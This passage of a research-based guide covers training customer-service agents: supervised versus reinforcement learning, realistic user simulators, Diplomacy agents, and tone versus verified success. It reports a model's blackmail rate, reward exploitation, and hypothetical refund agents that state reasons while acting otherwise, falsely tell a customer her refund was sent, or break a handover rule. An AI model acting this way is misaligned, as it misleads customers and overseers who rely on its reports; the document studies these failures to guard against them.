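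In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

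The refund team could adapt these methods by adding a reason to each demonstration, such as "Delivered 41 days ago and not faulty, so store credit". It could also write chats in which the agent advises a new clerk on difficult requests, and a document explaining why the shop has a 30-day limit and why a photo of a fault changes the answer. It is an open question whether this works as well for shop rules as for ethics. An agent can also learn to write a reason for refusing a refund as a matter of style and then give the refund anyway, so the team should still run the delivery-date test.

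### How far the training carries over

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised finetuning (SFT) on demonstrations with reinforcement learning (RL) on outcomes, using a card game and a street navigation task. It then tests the models with changed rules or images. In the card game, the jack, queen and king might all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Changing the refund limit to 14 days is the same kind of test. Models trained on outcomes coped with such changes, while models trained on demonstrations tended to apply the old rules.

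The outcome-trained models in the comparison still needed demonstrations. They had first gone through supervised finetuning, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format.

A reply, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), suggests that the explanation lies in the training data. It notes that small models sometimes reason better after supervised finetuning on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning, and it proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap in generalisation. This explanation is plausible because GRPO already does some filtering. Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from requests it always or never gets right, while supervised finetuning trains on those too.

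*Teaching Claude Why* also provides evidence against a simple division between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its experiments used supervised finetuning, and some of that training carried over to situations very different from those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

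Outcome training also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the rule. The practice requests have to include late ones, because otherwise an agent that always refunds will earn the full reward.

Even varied training may carry over less than developers hope. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same company published this update seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

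In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results can fit with Lindsey's view, because they come from the best methods found in a search, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A team that tries only one method should expect a result closer to the usual one.

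Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So for newer models, a good explanation in the transcript is weaker evidence of how the agent reached its decision. The team should keep some kinds of requests out of training and judge the agent by what it does with them.

### From symptom to remedy

A rising reward doesn't prove that the agent is improving either. In one run Verma describes, the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. The advice for such cases is to look at each part of the reward separately and audit the agent's behaviour before changing the training method. The table applies the same approach, starting from what the team can observe.

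| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Messages improve, but decisions from the same starting point don't | Wording dominates the training loss | Track the loss on decision tokens and give them more weight |
| The agent refunds nearly everyone | The examples contain too few late requests | Add late requests, with the reason for each decision |
| Exceptions seem random | Staff could see something the agent can't | Show the agent the missing information |
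| The agent does well until its first mistake | The demonstrations contain no mistakes to correct | Have Marta correct the agent's own chats |
| Customers' approval rises, but correct outcomes don't | The training rewards approval | Reward the state of the records instead |
| The outcome reward stays at zero | The agent never succeeds, or the program can't read its answers | Check the program, then finetune on successes or give partial credit |
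| The outcome reward swings without lasting gains | The result depends on too many turns or people | Reward a step that a program can check, such as looking up the date |
| The reward rises, but success on new requests falls | The agent is exploiting the reward | Inspect each part of the reward and require a correct outcome |
| The agent succeeds with simulated customers but not with real ones | It has adapted to its practice partner | Train with several simulators and test with people |
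| Messages become repetitive or strange | Language drift | Mix in supervised updates on the wording |
| The agent passes the test but fails on related requests | The training cases are too much like the test | Vary the cases, add reasons and set aside a new test |

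## When natural dialogue does help the task

An agent that has adapted to its practice partner needs a more realistic partner. The task of a model that plays the customer is to behave like a real one, so naturalness clearly matters there. It is harder to say when naturalness helps an agent with another goal, such as winning a game or settling a refund.

### Practising on realistic users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much a realistic simulated user helps in training an assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning and changed only the model that played the user. One simulator was a general-purpose model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after supervised finetuning on the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations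 with OpenAI's models. Two judge models scored each conversation, and their average score was the reward.

The researchers had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side and choose the better reply on each turn. They also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Language models check an assistant's reply to each one against a list of requirements.

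| Comparison | Share won, people choosing | Share won, WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the finetuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the finetuned simulator vs. trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |

The assistant that practised with the role-player showed no improvement that people could detect. Role-players tend to be cooperative and to write tidy, complete requests, and the assistant had learned to deal with users like that. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but 72.9 with the finetuned simulator. The assistant trained with the finetuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the simulator. Using a larger role-player didn't help significantly, but using a larger finetuned simulator did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more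 fluently without becoming more like a real user.

On WildBench, training with a realistic partner improved the assistant's communication with users more than its problem solving. The largest gains were in clarity, detail and cultural sensitivity, while numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly.

The 58.1% figure measures perceived success. This limitation matters less for a personal statement than for a refund, because the statement's quality depends in large part on the writer's opinion of it. But one participant praised an assistant for its bold headings, and nobody checked whether a statement would have impressed a university.

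The finetuned simulator learned by copying. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider this the wrong way to imitate a user. A person who dislikes a plan may write "bad idea" one day and something sarcastic the next, so their words are a poor guide to their opinion. The HumanLM model learns to describe the user's state: what the user believes, wants, feels and values, which side they take, and how they tend to communicate. A judge compares each description with the user's real reply, and reinforcement learning rewards a match. The model then reasons about these states before it replies.

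The tests used real news comments, book reviews, emails and other messages. The score measures how closely the states expressed in a simulated reply match those in the real one, with 100 as a perfect match. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5 without further training. Supervised finetuning on users' replies lowered this to 6.5, while HumanLM reached 13.2. The model finetuned on users' replies matched their tone well, but its replies were too long and often took the opposite side. All three scores are low, so predicting what a particular person will say is still very hard.

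In a second test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Neither of those models was trained by supervised finetuning, so this test doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between HumanLM and a model that was.

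The two studies seem to disagree about copying because they use simulators for different purposes. An assistant in training needs a realistic mix of users, including vague and impatient ones, and a simulator that copies users can supply that mix even if it gives a particular person the wrong opinion. A shop that wants to know how its regular customers would react to a 14-day limit needs the opinions to be right. Suh and colleagues didn't train an assistant against a simulator like HumanLM, so it is unclear whether more accurate opinions would also make a simulator better for training.

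They also warn that a simulator trained on WildChat would struggle with the long instructions in τ-bench. The refund team would do better to finetune a simulator on its own customers' messages. Marta's 5,000 chats contain plenty of these messages, but few from customers who wrote late.

### Playing with people who have habits

An agent can learn chess or Go by playing only against itself, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a good enough strategy won't lose on average to any opponent. But cooperation depends on conventions, so two agents that invented a private language could work together perfectly and still be useless to an English speaker.

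*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a version of Diplomacy without messages. Players still cooperate, for example by using their own units to support someone else's attack, but they have to infer each other's intentions from the moves. Any benefit from human-like behaviour therefore cannot come from wording.

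The researchers ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people who didn't know which player was the agent. A player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. The average score is therefore 1/7, or 14.3%.

| Agent | How it practised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Against itself, without human data | 13% |
| BRBot | Against copies of human players | 23% |
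| Diplodocus-Low | Against itself, staying near human play | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | The same, with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% |

With 50 games per agent, the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. DORA was clearly worse than the two Diplodocus agents, but the results don't show a clear difference between those two and BRBot. DORA does well against copies of itself, however, and the same method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game.

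Starting from human play wasn't enough to prevent the problem. Another agent began by imitating human players, then practised against itself with no penalty for moving away from human play. It got worse at predicting human moves as it trained. In games among a mixed group of agents, it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the Diplodocus agents.

Diplodocus uses the kind of search described earlier, in which a number *λ* sets the penalty for departing from human play, but it applies different penalties to itself and to the other players. To predict the other players' moves, it draws *λ* for each of them from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, which covers players who follow human habits closely and players who mostly try to score points. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with *λ* at 0.0001, which is almost no penalty.

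BRBot had no such penalty on its own play. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting people well, and less from resembling them, although Diplodocus also picks from a shortlist of moves that its training kept fairly human. For a refund agent, the equivalent is knowing that customers forget their order numbers and misremember delivery dates, which doesn't require writing like a customer.

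### Tone and resolution in live customer service

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, trained a customer service agent at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and tried it on real customers. They worked in stages:

- In the "cold start", a language model inferred the reasoning behind the replies of the best human staff. The researchers used this reasoning to generate new examples and finetuned the agent on the best of them.
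- In the first round of reinforcement learning, a judge rewarded dialogue quality (which includes empathy and natural expression), following the company's rules, and correct tool calls.
- The researchers then finetuned a fresh model on the best results and ran a second round. This round also penalised overlong replies, made-up content, and risky statements such as promising too much.

The table shows results for their strongest model. The first two scores are out of 5, and the last two columns come from test cases chosen to provoke such errors.

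| Version | Dialogue quality | Following rules | Risky statements | Made-up content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.28 | 3.33 | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| Copying staff replies only | 3.26 | 3.27 | 39.5% | 28.1% |
| Cold start | 3.81 | 3.43 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First reinforcement learning | 4.25 | 4.15 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 4.03 | 4.19 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

The cold start had roughly the same effect as supervised finetuning had on the refund agent. Dialogue quality rose by 0.53 points and rule-following by only 0.10, while made-up content nearly doubled, though risky statements fell sharply. Copying the staff's replies without the reasoning was even worse and didn't improve the dialogue. Rule-following improved once the training rewarded it. The same proprietary model was both the agent's starting point and the judge for the first two columns, so those scores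 may be generous, although human experts agreed well with the judge on a sample of 200 cases.

Naturalness and correctness improved together in the later stages. The share of replies that passed as human rose from 47.5% at the cold start to 60.5% in the final version.

In the live trial, the company randomly assigned customers to its existing agent or the new one. The figures are changes relative to the existing agent.

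| Service and version | Sessions that customers marked as resolved | Sessions handed to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Community support, cold start | +11.8% | −2.6% |
| Community support, final | +28.9% | −6.1% |
| Livestreams, cold start | +8.1% | −1.9% |
| Livestreams, final | +18.4% | −7.1% |

The first column measures perceived success, because customers decide whether to mark a session as resolved. The second counts handovers in the company's logs, so a customer's opinion can't alter it. But a handover isn't always a failure. At Marta's shop, an agent could reduce handovers by breaking the rule that it must pass on requests over €200. Neither column shows whether the problem was solved. The trial also can't show how much the agent's tone contributed to the results, because training changed its rule-following and tool use as well.

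### The same answers in different wording

Vanderlyn and Vu (2025), in *It's What You Say and How You Say It*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They built three chatbots that answer questions about business travel. One gives a single answer to each question, one always asks a fixed series of questions, and the third asks more or fewer questions depending on how the user phrases the request. They wrote every message at four levels of formality without changing the information.

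Before the chat, each of 66 participants saw an example of each level and chose the one they found most suitable. The researchers compared the results with an earlier study in which other people had used the same chatbots with one fixed style. A chat succeeded if the chatbot reached the answer to the user's assigned question, which the software could verify. Users also rated how well the chatbot had answered, from 1 to 4.

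| Chatbot | Success, fixed wording | Success, chosen wording | Rating, fixed wording | Rating, chosen wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 57% | 63% | 2.61 | 2.78 |
| Fixed questions | 44% | 55% | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Adapts its questions | 77% | 89% | 2.87 | 3.16 |

The choice of behaviour mattered more than the wording. With fixed wording, the adaptive chatbot succeeded 20 and 33 percentage points more often than the other two. Wording made a difference of 6 to 12 points, and its overall effect on verified success was statistically significant. Vanderlyn and Vu note that users said the chosen wording helped them understand the chatbot. Understanding a question helps users give a useful answer, and they can't reach the information if they give up.

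Participants chose styles at all four levels, from very formal to very casual, so a style helped when it suited the user, even if it wasn't the most conversational. However, the two groups took part in separate studies, with about 22 people per chatbot in each, and being offered a choice may have made people more patient.

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) found that ratings differed with an agent's personality but success did not. They had 150 people plan a day in New York with a GPT-4o agent whose personality was subdued, moderate or very pronounced. For the subdued setting, the prompt gave the agent low levels of traits such as friendliness, curiosity and conscientiousness.

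| Personality | Finished the plan in 10 minutes | Intelligence (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 7) | Would use it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdued | 44 of 50 | 3.88 | 5.30 | 4.31 |
| Moderate | 41 of 50 | 4.31 | 5.79 | 5.26 |
| Pronounced | 45 of 50 | 3.82 | 5.52 | 4.58 |

People thought the moderate agent was the most intelligent and trusted it most, but slightly fewer people finished the plan with it. That difference could easily be chance, and completion doesn't measure how good the plan was. Still, there is no sign that the more likeable agent got more done.

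Training an agent to please users can even reduce its success. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained an agent for finding and booking places such as restaurants and hotels, using a simulated user that expressed emotions. All four versions in the table first learned from human dialogues to recognise users' emotions and choose an appropriate tone. Success means the agent provided the right information and made any booking the user needed. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1.

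| Reward in reinforcement learning | Success | User's sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Sentiment | 49.0% | 0.404 |
| Success | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 |

Rewarding sentiment alone produced the happiest simulated users but the fewest successful dialogues. With a different language model, the same reward raised success slightly, so rewarding sentiment doesn't always reduce success. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, even with 3,000 dialogues per version.

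When people tried the agent, 91% said the version with both rewards had given them everything they needed, compared with 88% for a version without any training on emotion. These ratings again measure perceived success, and there were only about 100 for each version. The difference in clarifying questions was clearer, with the trained agent asking them in 73% of its chats, up from 53%. Clarifying questions may make an agent seem attentive, but the answers can also change what it books.

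### A working rule

These results suggest that natural dialogue contributes to success when the other party's response to it changes the outcome. Wording mattered for the travel chatbots because users had to understand a question before they could answer it. It made no measurable difference to trip planning, where people had a short list of steps and finished them whether or not they liked the agent.

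The refund agent meets both situations. Dana has already given her order number and the reason for her request, so once the agent has read her message, its tone can't affect whether the €40 arrives. But a customer whose toaster developed a fault after 41 days has to send a photo, and may not bother if the agent asks for it curtly. The chance of settling such a request is

*P*(settled) = *P*(customer sends the photo) × *P*(agent then handles it correctly)

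Natural dialogue can help an agent more when its strategy is already good. Suppose 80% of customers send a photo after a friendly request and 60% after a stiff one. If the agent handles 90% of the photos correctly, friendliness raises its success rate from 54% to 72%. If it handles only 30% correctly, the rate rises from 18% to 24%. An agent that never asks for a photo settles none of these customers' requests, however friendly it is.

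The team can apply the rule with the earlier test that swaps the moves and the wording, but it also has to decide how long to wait before measuring the outcome. The participants who planned a trip were paid to take part, so they had a reason to finish even with an agent they disliked. A real traveller might stop using such an agent, so a personality that has no effect on one trip could matter over a year.

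The rule fails when success is measured by the customer's response, as it was in ByteDance's trial. The second refund agent warmly told Dana that her €40 was on its way but never sent it. If that warmth leads her to mark the chat as resolved, it has changed the recorded outcome, so under the rule it contributed to success even though she is still owed the money.

Something like this may have happened in the trial. Customers marked more sessions as resolved with the cold-start version than with the existing agent, even though the cold start had nearly doubled the rate of made-up content in tests. This is only a suspicion, because those tests used unusually difficult cases, the existing agent may have made things up just as often, and handovers to staff also fell.

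The rule must therefore also require evidence of success that the customer's impression of the chat can't change. For a refund, this is the payment record. If the shop has no such record, it can ask Dana a few days later whether the refund arrived, when she will have checked her bank account.

Some tasks can't meet this condition. When Suh and colleagues asked people which assistant had helped more with a blog post, there was no payment record to check the answers against, and asking again a week later would only have produced another opinion. A developer in that position can still test whether people prefer the same assistant when both drafts have the same formatting and similar length, but should report the result as a preference, not as task success.
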